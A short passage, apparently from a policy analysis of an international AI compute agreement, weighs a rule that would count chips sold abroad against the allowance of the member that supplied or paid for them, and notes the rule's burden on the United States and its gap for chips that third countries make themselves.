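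The members would not have to prove intent if they counted chips abroad against the allowance of whichever member supplied or paid for them. Each member would then have a reason to watch what its companies' foreign customers were doing. But the rule would be a heavy burden for the United States, whose companies supply most of the world's AI chips, and it would not cover chips that a third country made for itself.
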